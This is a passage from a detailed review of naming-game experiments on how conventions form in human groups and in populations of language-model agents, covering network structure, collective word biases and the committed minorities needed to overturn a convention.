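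The experiment was also limited in group size, because recruiting more than 100 people for the same live game was impractical. Centola and Baronchelli did not try 96 players on the sparse networks, since consensus becomes harder as groups grow and groups of 24 and 48 had already failed to agree. That reasoning is sound for a game of the same length. For longer games and larger groups, they extrapolate from the model, which they call a speculation based on the model's agreement with the data.

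The extrapolation is better supported for the ring than for the random network. Ring players formed compact regions with disputed borders, as the model predicts for the start of the process, and the theory of what happens next is based on how borders move, which is simple. On a random network, the crucial event is the late takeover by one name, and no group in these trials played long enough to reach it.

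### A repetition in 2026

Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026), in *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, repeated the face-naming game with new participants. They ran 12 groups, six of 20 people and six of 50. At each size, three groups played on a ring with four neighbours per person and three played with full mixing. Each participant played 40 rounds. Before the game, all participants read about the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, because the study was mainly about a second game based on that story.

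The result was the same as in 2015. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the share of each group that gave the most common name. The growth coefficient was 0.09 per round in mixed groups and about 0.01 on the ring. An earlier draft, *Neighborhood topology shapes narrative interaction dynamics in networked groups*, also measured the variety of names by their entropy, which is high when many names are about equally common and zero when only one is left. Entropy fell by about 0.06 per round in mixed groups and by 0.02 on the ring.

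By the end, about 80 per cent of participants on both the ring and the mixed network were repeating their own previous name. This share rose early and then levelled off on the ring, while in mixed groups it rose steadily. Ring players therefore settled earlier, but on several different names.

Priniski and colleagues simulated the naming game and found that the variety of names fell faster than it did among people, on both networks. This weakness was not apparent from the 95 per cent figure. A model in which agents sometimes draw on their own prior ideas of a suitable name, and do so less as the game goes on, came closer to the human results. An agent can be less likely to choose a name in its inventory than the rules assume, so a model can fit most individual choices and still be wrong about how fast the group converges.

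If people are generally slower than the model, the 180 rounds for a random network are an underestimate. But weaker incentives may explain some of the 2026 participants' slowness. They earned a point for each match, and only the player with the most points received a $10 bonus, whereas the 2015 players earned money with every match. The 2026 study had no random network, so it did not test whether people on one would eventually agree.

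In the second game, participants had to match hashtags about the Fukushima story. The hashtags were not interchangeable, because #Tsunami and #Setsuden (the Japanese campaign to save electricity) refer to different parts of the story. People kept trying new hashtags for longer than in the first game, and only about half were repeating their own previous answer by the end. Mixed groups still agreed faster than rings, but the gap between the two growth coefficients shrank from 0.08 to 0.03. Network structure mattered more when the options were arbitrary, as they are in the naming game.

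Even names may not be entirely arbitrary. "Emily" matched in 65 per cent of the games in which someone typed it, and "Maddie" and "Taylor" in 60 per cent. These rates must partly reflect groups that had already settled on one of the names. But people in separate groups may also tend to think of the same names, which would speed up agreement on any network. The data from neither study are enough to fully separate the two effects.

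### Gestures in groups of four

In the 2015 experiment, paired strangers typed a name at the same time, which is an unusual way to agree on one. Richie, Hall and colleagues point out in *Converging evidence* that people who need a name for something usually propose one, describe the thing, point at it, or accept or change the other person's suggestion. They therefore asked students who knew no sign language to describe 25 everyday objects to each other using only gestures. Their criticism applies to what the 2015 task shows about language, but it matters less for conventions in general, and the task's artificial rules allowed a direct comparison with the naming game.

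Each of their 16 groups had four people. In half the design, all six pairs talked to each other. In the other half, one person was a hub who talked to the other three, and those three never talked to each other. The researchers coded each gesture by its parts, so a gesture for a cow could be coded as "horns" plus "milking" or "milking" plus "drinking", and measured how much group members differed in the parts they used.

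Which groups agreed faster depends on whether speed is measured per time slot or per conversation. In the fully connected groups, differences shrank about 40 per cent faster per time slot but nearly 30 per cent more slowly per conversation. These groups held two conversations at once, while a hub can hold only one, so they had twice as many conversations in the same time. The 2015 experiment did not have this problem, because players completed about the same number of rounds on all three networks.

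Richie and colleagues suggest that a hub can set a standard for the others to follow, whereas four people who all talk to each other first have to settle whose gestures to use. They also say that a fully connected group may have more to remember. The evidence for the reversal is thin. The Bayes factor, which compares how well models with and without the effect fit the data, was about 1.1, where 1 favors neither model. Leaving out one unusual group weakened the effect enough that it could be zero.

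On both networks, partners picked the right object about 80 per cent of the time from the start and nearly always by the end. The gestures resembled what they stood for, so people could understand each other without a shared convention. Names do not resemble faces, so players who had not agreed on a name lost money.

### Invented languages in groups of eight

Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2020), in *The Role of Social Network Structure in the Emergence of Linguistic Structure*, found no effect of the kind of network on how much people agreed by the end. They had 21 groups of eight Dutch speakers create a written language to describe moving shapes. Seven groups were fully connected, seven were small-world networks with half of the possible links, and seven had as many links as the small-world networks but included one well-connected hub. Labels became increasingly similar in all the groups.

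This does not contradict the 2015 result. Everyone in the small-world groups was at most two steps from everyone else, and Centola and Baronchelli had already found that the differences between networks disappeared with 12 players. The groups also started with shared names, because each member named one of the first eight scenes and everyone then saw all eight names three times.

The labels in this study also soon stopped being arbitrary. Most groups developed systems in which one part of a word stood for the shape and another for its movement. Such a system helps people understand words they have never heard, whereas knowing one name in the naming game doesn't help anyone guess another.

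Networks did affect how much the groups differed from each other. Small-world groups varied most, and groups with a hub varied least. In some small-world groups the members agreed closely, while in others they kept using their own labels until the end. Raviv and colleagues suggest that frequent contact within small subgroups preserves chance differences more easily. An average over several groups can therefore hide that some of them stay divided, which also applies to the 2015 experiment because it ran few trials on each network.

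### When people are trying to agree as a group

Players in the face-naming game had no reason to care about the rest of their group. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Judd and colleagues in which 36 people were explicitly asked to agree on a colour, and each could see their neighbours' current colours. The network consisted of six communities. Links between distant parts of it helped the groups to agree, as shortcuts do in simulations, although players in the naming game neither see several neighbours at once nor aim for global agreement.

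Kearns and colleagues used the same number of people and let them choose between red and blue, but gave them conflicting interests. When half of the players, placed at random in the network, would earn more from red and the other half from blue, only 57 per cent of trials ended in consensus. When a minority with a common preference held the well-connected positions, 89 per cent did. Hubs therefore had more influence in this experiment than in the direct version of the naming game, where they mostly listen.

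Garrod and Doherty had pairs of people describe their positions in a maze to each other. Communities of up to ten people who changed partners agreed more slowly at first than pairs who always played together, but their agreement ended up more stable and led to more successful games. The mixed groups in the 2015 experiment also failed more at first but succeeded more later.

Outside the laboratory, the closest parallels are young sign languages. In Nicaragua, some deaf people have invented signs with their hearing relatives, who speak Spanish among themselves, so the deaf person is the hub of a small network. Others use Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has about 1,500 signers who sign with each other. Richie and two other researchers had found earlier that the first signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language agreed more on their signs for common things than the members of these families did, although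 both groups had been developing their signs for about as long.

In Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, used in a village community, many common signs differ slightly from family to family. Linguists who study the language say this is partly because relatives probably sign more with each other than with the rest of the community. The differences may also show which family a signer belongs to. If so, people would have a reason to keep them that players in the face-naming game did not have.

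## Sixteen language-model agents on eight small networks

Researchers have also run the naming game with agents based on large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. Each agent is given a description of the game and a list of its recent results, and replies with a name. It has no programmed rule for picking one, so researchers have to observe how it behaves, much as they do with people.

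### Agreement in well-mixed groups

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had both agents in each pair pick one of ten letters at the same time. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games, including its partners' letters. Its instructions described a 100-round game between two players, so it had no indication that it belonged to a group or that its partners changed. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

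The groups still agreed on a letter, by population round 15 with three of the four models tested and later with Llama 2, the least advanced. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) defines a population round as N interactions in a group of N agents. If the earlier paper used the same unit, 15 rounds in a group of 24 are 360 games, or 30 per agent, compared with the 20 to 22 that mixed groups of 24 people needed in 2015. Groups of 200 agents took about as many rounds as groups of 24. The naming game behaves similarly when there are few names to choose from, because the number of games per agent then grows only with the logarithm of N.

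When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked each about half the time in their first game, but their groups usually settled on M. The researchers traced this to how agents responded to their history. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, picked M next in 85 per cent of cases. When the two letters were swapped in that history, agents picked Q in only 45 per cent of cases.

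Llama 3.1 groups that started with every agent using the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without outside influence. This cannot happen in the naming game, where consensus is irreversible.

### How the agents update

Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a first game that matched, and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. A speaker in the naming game, by contrast, changes nothing after a failure.

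If both agents in a pair switch after a mismatch, they swap letters, and each letter keeps the same number of users. Agents who looked only at their last game and always switched after a mismatch would never reach consensus. Consensus requires agents who weigh several games or sometimes depart from this pattern.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, measured departures from the naming game's rules more directly. They kept the ordinary game, with 50 to 150 well-mixed agents, but had a language model answer for the hearer. The model received the hearer's word list and the speaker's word, then answered yes (a success) or no (a failure).

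This allows two kinds of error. A hearer that knows the word may say no, so a match that should have shortened both lists changes nothing. A hearer that does not know the word may say yes, drop its whole list and adopt the stranger's word. If hearers say yes to known words with probability π and to unknown words with probability φ, the lead of the larger of two camps grows at the rate

C × (3π − 2φ − 1)/2

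where C is again the share of agents who know both words. With φ = 0 this is the earlier formula for agents who only sometimes delete their other names after a match, with its threshold at one third. Saying yes to unknown words raises the threshold. The table gives the measured rates as the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, rose from 0.05 to 2.

| Hearer | Says yes to a known word (π) | Says yes to an unknown word (φ) | 3π − 2φ − 1 |
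| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming-game rules | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | about 100% throughout | near 0% after the early games | about 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | falls from 100% to 55% | up to 50% early on at the highest temperature | falls, and is briefly negative at the highest |
| Phi-3 14B | falls from 75% to 30% | near 0% | falls from 1.25 to −0.1 |

So Mistral nearly follows the rules of the naming game, while the other two models depart from them in opposite ways. De Nobili and colleagues write that every model reached consensus at every temperature, but they also report that some Phi-3 groups had not done so after 175,000 interactions. In the naming game, 150 agents would need only a few thousand. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents missed so many matches that they accumulated up to 34 words each. At the highest, they missed even more matches but kept short word lists and agreed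 sooner.

The wording of the question may account for some of these errors. The prompt asked "Do we add w to the list?" The natural answer is yes when the word is missing, but the program treated yes as recognition. The researchers acknowledge that another wording could change the rates, but they did not test one. Their agents also differ from those of Flint Ashery and colleagues, which chose a letter using a record of past games instead of judging a list.

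### Eight networks with the same number of links

All of these groups were well mixed. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert placed 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each agent had three neighbours. In each game, the program drew one of the 24 links at random, and the two agents on that link each picked one of ten letters for the same 100 or −50 points. In 2,000 trials without history, the model picked each of the ten letters about equally often.

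The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 games. There were 18 runs for each combination of network and memory length, or 432 runs in total, each lasting 1,600 games. The paper counts 16 games as one turn per agent, but each game involves two agents, so 16 games give each agent two turns on average. Each agent played about 200 games per run.

The eight networks come from a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden peaks. Groups on networks with shorter paths earned more. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports that the average distance between two agents rises from 2.20 steps on network A to 3.87 on network H.

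| Network | Longest distance between two agents | Average clustering coefficient | Label in the 2026 paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0.00 | decentralized |
| B | 4 | 0.00 | decentralized |
| C | 5 | 0.06 | decentralized |
| D | 6 | 0.25 | decentralized |
| E | 6 | 0.50 | centralized |
| F | 6 | 0.37 | centralized |
| G | 9 | 0.37 | centralized |
| H | 9 | 0.44 | centralized |

The label "centralized" is misleading here because it suggests a hub, and every agent has the same number of neighbours. Networks E to H have long paths and many triangles, so they are called clustered networks below, and A to D are called short-path networks.

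Network E shows how clustering limits the links between groups. If four agents are linked in every pair but one, the five links inside the group use ten of their 12 link ends, so only two links lead out. Four such groups joined in a ring match the clustering, distances and other path measures that the paper lists for E. Networks A and B have no triangles, so four connected agents there can have at most four links among themselves, and at least four links lead out.

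### Choosing what partners chose

To find out what rule the agents followed, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their choices with two standard models of learning. In fictitious play, an agent picks the letter its partners have used most often in the games it remembers. In reinforcement learning, it picks the letter that has earned it the most points per use.

The two rules usually agree once agents start to match their partners, but they can differ before that. Suppose an agent said P and then Q, and both partners said Y. Fictitious play picks Y. Under reinforcement learning, P and Q have each lost 50 points and the other eight letters, including Y, are tied, so the rule does not favor Y.

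Fictitious play gave more probability to the letters that the agents picked, at every memory length and especially at memory 2. Under fictitious play, an agent whose partners have all used X and then all switch to Y needs two games before Y is ahead in a memory of two, three in a memory of five and six in a memory of ten. A naming-game agent needs two interactions to change its name, however long its history. Long memory therefore makes these agents slower to change than naming-game agents, although they follow recent partners and not their own past rewards.

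### High success with several letters left

In the median run, no more than three letters were still in use after about 200 games. Fewer than half of the runs had reached a single letter by game 400. The table gives the average success rate over the last 50 games and the settling time, which is the number of games after which the count of letters in use stayed no more than 0.5 above its final level.

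| Memory | Success, short-path networks | Success, clustered networks | Settling time, short-path | Settling time, clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 games | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 5 games | 91.5% | 90.6% | 482 | 284 |
| 10 games | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

On both kinds of network, longer memory lowered success and left more letters in use. The drop in success was sharper on the short-path networks. At every memory length, more letters remained in use on the clustered networks than on the short-path ones, where the final number was close to one.

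At memory 10, neighbours matched more often on clustered networks even though the population as a whole was more divided. In network E, for example, if two neighbouring groups in the ring use one letter and the other two use another, only two of the 24 links join agents who disagree, and 92 per cent of games succeed. Even with a different letter in each group, 83 per cent succeed. On a network without triangles, a similar division leaves more links between agents who disagree, so more games fail.

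### What quick settling means

With memory 10, clustered networks settled in 190 games and short-path networks in 615. Clustered networks settled sooner because they stopped with several letters still in use. A run counts as settled once it stays at its final number of letters, and a run that ends with one letter has to eliminate more of them than a run that ends with three. The settling times therefore do not show that clustered networks agreed three times as fast.

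Fictitious play also suggests why they stopped. Consider an agent at the edge of a group in network E, with two neighbours who always use the group's letter and one outsider who always uses another. The agent's remembered games are then a random sample in which a third of the letters are foreign. If it breaks ties by coin toss, it says the foreign letter

- 33 per cent of the time with memory 2
- 21 per cent of the time with memory 5
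- 14 per cent of the time with memory 10.

When agents have a short memory, letters from outside can enter a group and spread. The contest between letters is then long and unsettled, but one letter can take over. Agents with a long memory are barely affected by most of what the outsider says, so each group soon settles on its own letter. In the classical model, communities with few outside links keep their own names for a similar reason.

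On short-path networks, an agent's neighbours rarely play with each other, so the agent gets little consistent support for any one letter. It is also more likely to encounter the most common letter. Long memory delays agreement on these networks because agents still count old games played with abandoned letters.

The size of these differences depends on how strictly one defines settling. If the number of letters may exceed its final level by 1 instead of 0.5, the settling time on clustered networks drops from 926 games to 424 for memory 2 and from 190 to 70 for memory 10. So at memory 2, a single extra letter accounts for much of the settling time. The direction of the effects stayed the same for tolerances between 0.25 and 1.5 letters.

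The count of letters has a weakness too, because it includes every letter that agents used in the period, however rarely. One wavering agent can therefore add a letter to the count just as a settled group can. The success rates help to distinguish these cases only on average.

### Agents between groups

Agents that sat between groups matched less often than other agents in the same network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured each agent's betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other agents that pass through it. An agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average matched about 7 percentage points less often with memory 10, and about 5 points less often with memory 2. This gap appeared in all eight networks.

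Agents whose neighbours are linked to each other did better, especially when they had longer memories. In network E, the two agents at the edges of each group have a clustering coefficient of one third, and the two inner agents have two thirds. The fitted slopes imply that the inner agents' success is about 8 points higher at memory 2 and 13 points higher at memory 10. The effects of clustering and of connecting groups are probably not separate, since the agents with low clustering in E are also the ones that connect the groups.

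The prompt shows these agents their own letter, the partner's letter and the result for each remembered game, but not which neighbour the partner was. A person who links two groups can use a different word with each, but these agents have to pick one letter for all three neighbours, so some of their games must fail if the neighbours disagree.

### How far the results reach

The runs do not show whether the splits are permanent. On clustered networks with memory 10, the number of letters stopped falling after about 190 games and stayed level for another 1,400, or some 175 games per agent, which is good evidence of a long-lasting state. But 16 naming-game agents on a plain ring always agree eventually, and the estimate for a ring divided into two halves is that they would need about 1,150 interactions on average. A limit of 1,600 games therefore leaves little margin on networks where borders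 move slowly, even if it is ample for random ones.

The 432 runs provide a lot of evidence about these eight networks, but the comparison between clustered and short-path networks rests on only four examples of each. Networks D and F, which the paper puts in different groups, have the same longest distance between agents and fairly similar clustering (0.25 and 0.37). Every network had 16 agents with three neighbours each, so the runs cannot show how the effects change with network size.

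One model, Gemini, made all the choices, and it had to reply with only a letter, without reasoning first. To check whether other models would choose alike, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed two of them 240 histories from games 100 to 200, when several letters were still competing. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

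This is strong agreement on single choices, but the researchers did not rerun the games with these models. If two models differ in one choice in 20, about one game in ten contains a choice that the other model would not have made, and later choices depend on earlier ones. As the Llama 3.1 groups that favoured M show, a small asymmetry in individual choices can decide which letter a whole population adopts.

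Small changes to a prompt can also affect results more than the network does. He and colleagues gave the map-search task to 16 agents running on another model, gpt-oss-120b, on the same eight networks. Agents with shorter paths earned significantly more only if their prompt included a sentence instructing them to pick their first point at random. Adding that sentence raised earnings by more than three times the estimated difference between the networks. First choices in the letter game were already close to random, so this problem does not arise there, but the result is a reason to test more than one prompt.

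### Does a shared letter count as a norm?

Agents can all use the same letter without having a norm in the sense that people do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a definition that does not depend on what goes on inside the agents. Under this definition, a norm is a regularity in a group's behaviour that could have been different and that the members maintain by affecting something each of them has at stake. Researchers can test whether the behaviour could have been different by running the same system many times and checking whether it settles on different behaviours.

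By this definition, the agreement that Flint Ashery and colleagues found in groups of 24 is a norm. The agents converge, they can raise or lower each other's scores, and different runs end with different letters, though the bias towards some letters weakens this last point. Anagnou and Salge add that the researchers supplied the stake by telling agents to maximise points, which they could earn only by matching. The result therefore shows that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one. It may not hold at every group size. Flint and colleagues found that the bias towards one word grows with the group until every run that agrees ends with that word, and Anagnou and Salge do not call that outcome a norm.

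Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, had raised the more basic doubt that the agents might only be repeating what their training data says about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer correctly predicted how the group would end up. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code keeps only the last matched word after a success, which biases later games towards that word.

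In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that deleting other words after a match is a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the answer was always one player. A model working from that assumption would recommend keeping the first letter that works. If all agents in a large group did so, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. The agreement in their experiment must therefore come from agents changing their letters in response to new partners.

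This argument rebuts the claim that the models recite a known outcome, but they may still have learned in training to copy a partner, which is enough to produce agreement in a well-mixed group. The network results fit that explanation. On clustered networks with long memory, the same habit left groups within a single population using different letters, although the models predicted quick convergence.

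## Language-model policies on networks of up to 100,000 agents

Runs with many more than 16 agents take a lot of compute because every choice needs a reply from a language model. If 100,000 agents play 20 games each, the run needs two million replies, and comparing networks takes hundreds of such runs.

Flint and colleagues ask a model in advance what it would do in every situation an agent can face, so they don't have to query it during the simulation. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) then places agents with these recorded choices on networks.

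### Recording a model's choices

The agents choose between two words and remember their last five games, including their own word and their partner's word in each. A game can go four ways, so the number of possible memories, from empty to full, is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

For each possible memory, Flint and colleagues wrote the prompt a live agent would receive, with the rules, the payoffs and the history of games. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next, so they took the probabilities of the two permitted words and rescaled them to add up to 1. The resulting list of 1,365 probabilities, one per memory, is the model's policy for that pair of words. In a simulation, each agent looks up the probability for its current memory and uses it to draw a word.

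The list keeps uneven reactions like those of the live Llama 3.1 agents that came to favour M. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, those agents also dropped a letter that had just worked if the next game was a mismatch, 84 per cent of the time for M and 94 per cent for Q.

To check the method, Flint and colleagues had the model Phi-4 answer the full prompt 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible histories of three games with "his" and "her". The answers differed significantly from the recorded probabilities in four of the 64 cases, about as many as expected by chance, and the more likely word always matched. In three further comparisons, simulated groups ended on each word about as often as groups of live agents.

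The recorded policies cover GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and eleven word pairs from a test of social stereotypes, such as she/he and young/old. Both studies count time in population rounds, in which each agent plays two games on average.

### Larger groups are more predictable

In well-mixed groups, the preference for one word grew with group size. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and all runs with 1,000. The outcome was already certain with two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but took about 10,000 agents to become certain when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White". The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's university summary of the study.

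The effect arises because one word's typical chance lead, about 1/N^0.5 of a population of N agents, shrinks as the population grows, while a bias in the policy pushes every agent in the same direction at any size.

A group can settle on a word that its agents did not prefer at the start. Llama agents with an empty memory favour "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more usually end on "gay". QwQ agents start out neutral on all eleven pairs, yet their large groups still favour one word. For her/his, all four models start with nearly the same preferences, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups settle on "her" and the other two on "his". A naming game whose agents simply favour one word can amplify that preference but cannot create or reverse it. The language models' group preferences must therefore also depend on how agents react to their history.

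For many pairs of words, equations for very large groups show that either word would last if everybody already used it, but groups that start with empty memories always reach the same one. Anagnou and Salge do not call this outcome a norm because they do not count a word that no group reaches as a real alternative.

### Pairs that never settle

Two Llama pairs, young/old and more/less, behave differently from all the others. Small mixed groups agree on a word, but large ones do not.

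Flint and colleagues explain this by calculating what happens when a few agents deviate from a word that everyone else uses. For most pairs, at least one word is stable, so the deviating agents return to it. With more/less, the deviation grows whichever word the group started from, doubling every three to four games per agent by the calculated rates. With young/old, it grows from one word but neither grows nor shrinks noticeably from the other. Large groups with these two pairs therefore stay in a mixed state in which agents keep hearing both words.

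The naming game has a similar state when agents are slow to delete alternative names.

Chance can still end the mixed state in a small group. Passaro and colleagues found that well-mixed groups of 100 agents took an average of about 950 population rounds to agree on more/less, while groups of 200 took 189,000, about 200 times as long. None of the groups of 1,000 agreed within 100,000 population rounds (200,000 games per agent). Their mixed state is metastable by the definition used for communities.

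### Four networks

Passaro and colleagues simulated 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents on four networks. The table describes them for 10,000 agents.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Uneven power-law | 4 to 100; half have four or five, 2.5% have 36 or more | 8.6 |
| Near-even power-law | at least 4; 84% have four or five | 4.8 |
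| Random regular | exactly 4 | 4 |

The share of agents with k neighbours falls as k^−2.5 in one power-law network and as k^−5 in the other, so only the first has many hubs. In all the sparse networks, links join agents at random.

In most games, the program drew a link at random, and the agents at its two ends each picked a word at the same time. A hub therefore speaks as often as it listens, whereas in the direct naming game it mostly listens. Each condition had 1,000 runs, or 300 with 100,000 agents. A run counted as reaching consensus when more than 98 per cent of recent games succeeded.

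Agents on a ring can be split between words and still have a high success rate, but on these networks a split would be hard to miss. If a connected group of 2 per cent of the agents used its own word on the random regular network, its links to the other agents alone would make about 2 per cent of games fail.

### How much sparse links slow agreement

For QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4, full mixing was fastest, followed by the uneven network, the near-even network and the random regular network. The order was the same at all four population sizes, and it also held when the program picked an agent first and then one of its neighbours.

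With four neighbours per agent, QwQ populations of 10,000 took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as well-mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, no pair took more than 1.8 times as long. With 256 neighbours, or about 2.5 per cent of the population, none took more than 1.05 times as long. In the classical model, more neighbours also sped up agreement on random networks.

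Llama did not follow this order. Its well-mixed populations agreed on nine pairs. The network had no clear effect on three of these, and the order was completely reversed for three others.

On the uneven network, hubs typically reached a given success rate in about two thirds of the time that agents with four or five neighbours took, but they had played about eight times as many games by then. An agent's success therefore depended mostly on how far the whole population had progressed, and much less on its own experience.

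### Two pairs whose winner changes

In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o.

For the pair she/he, "she" won 95 per cent of well-mixed runs with 1,000 agents and every well-mixed run with more agents. With four neighbours per agent, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. For the pair tall/short, "tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of well-mixed runs, while "short" won between 94.5 and 100 per cent of runs on the random regular network.

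The reversal became stronger in larger populations, where chance would matter less. The network therefore changed which word the population favoured, as well as how quickly it agreed. In the classical naming game, the two words are interchangeable, so a network cannot make the population favour one of them.

### A pair that agrees only on sparse, even networks

Large mixed groups of Llama agents stay undecided between "young" and "old", but every run with this pair reached consensus on the two networks where agents have similar numbers of neighbours. The table shows the share of runs that reached consensus and, for the last two networks, the median time in population rounds.

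| Agents | Fully connected | Uneven | Near-even | Random regular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 100%, 108 | 100%, 64 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100%, 194 | 100%, 77 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 100%, 267 | 100%, 79 |

On the random regular network, increasing the population a hundredfold lengthened the process by only about a quarter. Consensus was harder to reach with more/less. In the main simulations, it occurred only on that network with 1,000 agents, in 10 per cent of runs.

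In these networks, unlike under full mixing, agents have few neighbours and keep the same ones. To separate the two effects, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all links before every game while keeping each agent's number of neighbours fixed. Neither Llama pair then reached consensus in any of the 300 runs per condition, at any population size. Llama agents still reached consensus every time on African/White, which they normally settle, so reshuffling does not itself prevent agreement. Playing the same few partners repeatedly allows agreement on young/old.

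The control is more informative for the random regular network. When all agents have equally many neighbours and the links change before every game, the equations are identical to those for a well-mixed population, however few neighbours each agent has. In large populations, any difference between the fixed network and full mixing, including the slower agreement and the two reversed winners, must therefore come from agents keeping the same neighbours.

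Passaro and colleagues do not describe step by step how lasting neighbours resolve the mixed state. One likely explanation is that an agent with four neighbours and a memory of five games must remember at least one neighbour twice, so two neighbours who match can keep confirming each other's word. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, five remembered games almost always involve five different partners, whose words are close to a random sample of the whole population.

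The times for 200 agents fit this explanation. Young/old took about 51 population rounds with four neighbours and 2,160 with full mixing. Half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, had occurred by about 13 neighbours.

For pairs that would settle anyway, the same local agreements usually cause delay. On the uneven network, reshuffling the links cut the median consensus time by 14 per cent overall and by 45 per cent for the ten slowest conditions. Agents with few neighbours did better at first when their partners stayed the same. With reshuffled links, they typically took 15 per cent longer to reach a 60 per cent success rate, compared with 4 per cent longer for hubs. As in the classical model, lasting neighbours help agents match early but delay agreement across the whole population. Young/old is unusual because its global convention depends on local agreement.

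### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

A population with an established convention can also contain a committed minority of agents who always use another word. If this minority is too small to overturn the convention, the disagreement is permanent.

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), with 194 people who played the face-naming game in ten well-mixed online groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began using the same new name every time.

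The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one minority below 25 per cent and one of at least 25 per cent. In one pair, the two minorities differed by a single person. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. At the end, an average of 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name in the groups where the minority failed, compared with at least 72 per cent in the groups where it succeeded.

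The researchers explain the threshold with a simple rule. People remember the names their last M partners used and choose the most common one. Suppose a share p of the group is committed to the new name, and x is the share of all choices that use it. If P(x) is the probability that the new name is the most common in a sample of M choices, with ties decided by coin toss, then the group is in balance when

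x = p + (1 − p) × P(x)

When p is small, the equation has a solution with a small x, and the group stays near it, with the old name still dominant. Above a certain p, this solution disappears and the new name takes over. For a memory length of M = 12, which fits the participants' behaviour well, the equation gives a threshold of about 24.2 per cent, and the researchers' simulations of large populations gave 24.3 per cent. For M = 5, the memory length in the language-model studies, the equation gives 16.5 per cent.

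As Centola and colleagues say, the 25 per cent figure is therefore not a constant of human behaviour. It depends on memory, and people outside the laboratory may be attached to the old convention for reasons other than payment. It also comes only from well-mixed groups.

### Language models in mixed groups

The share of committed agents needed to replace a convention varies much more among language models. In the live groups of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, it ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to a 67 per cent majority for Llama 2. Replacing the word a model's groups usually settle on took more committed agents than replacing the rival word.

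Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran groups of 24 agents with twelve smaller open models and ten names to choose from. For seven models, the smallest tested minority that won at least half of the runs was 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the group. For two others, a minority of 40 per cent won fewer than half. None of the seven estimates falls between 21 and 25 per cent, but if the tested shares rose in steps of ten points, a true threshold of 25 per cent would appear as 30.

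### Committed agents at hubs and at the edges

Passaro and colleagues put committed agents on the 10,000-agent networks. All other agents started with a memory full of the opposite word. The critical share was the smallest share of committed agents that won at least half of 200 runs. The table gives its median over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random places | At agents with fewest neighbours |
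| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven power-law | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Near-even power-law | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

Hubs were the cheapest place to start from in every condition, or tied for cheapest.

The six medians are easier to understand as shares of links. The program draws links at random, so an agent with twice as many links takes part in twice as many games. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.6 per cent of agents, a random 16 per cent, and the 35 per cent with the fewest neighbours each have about 16 per cent of all link ends. On the near-even network, the three groups each have about 13 per cent. Wherever the committed agents were, they typically had to supply about the same share of the words the population heard.

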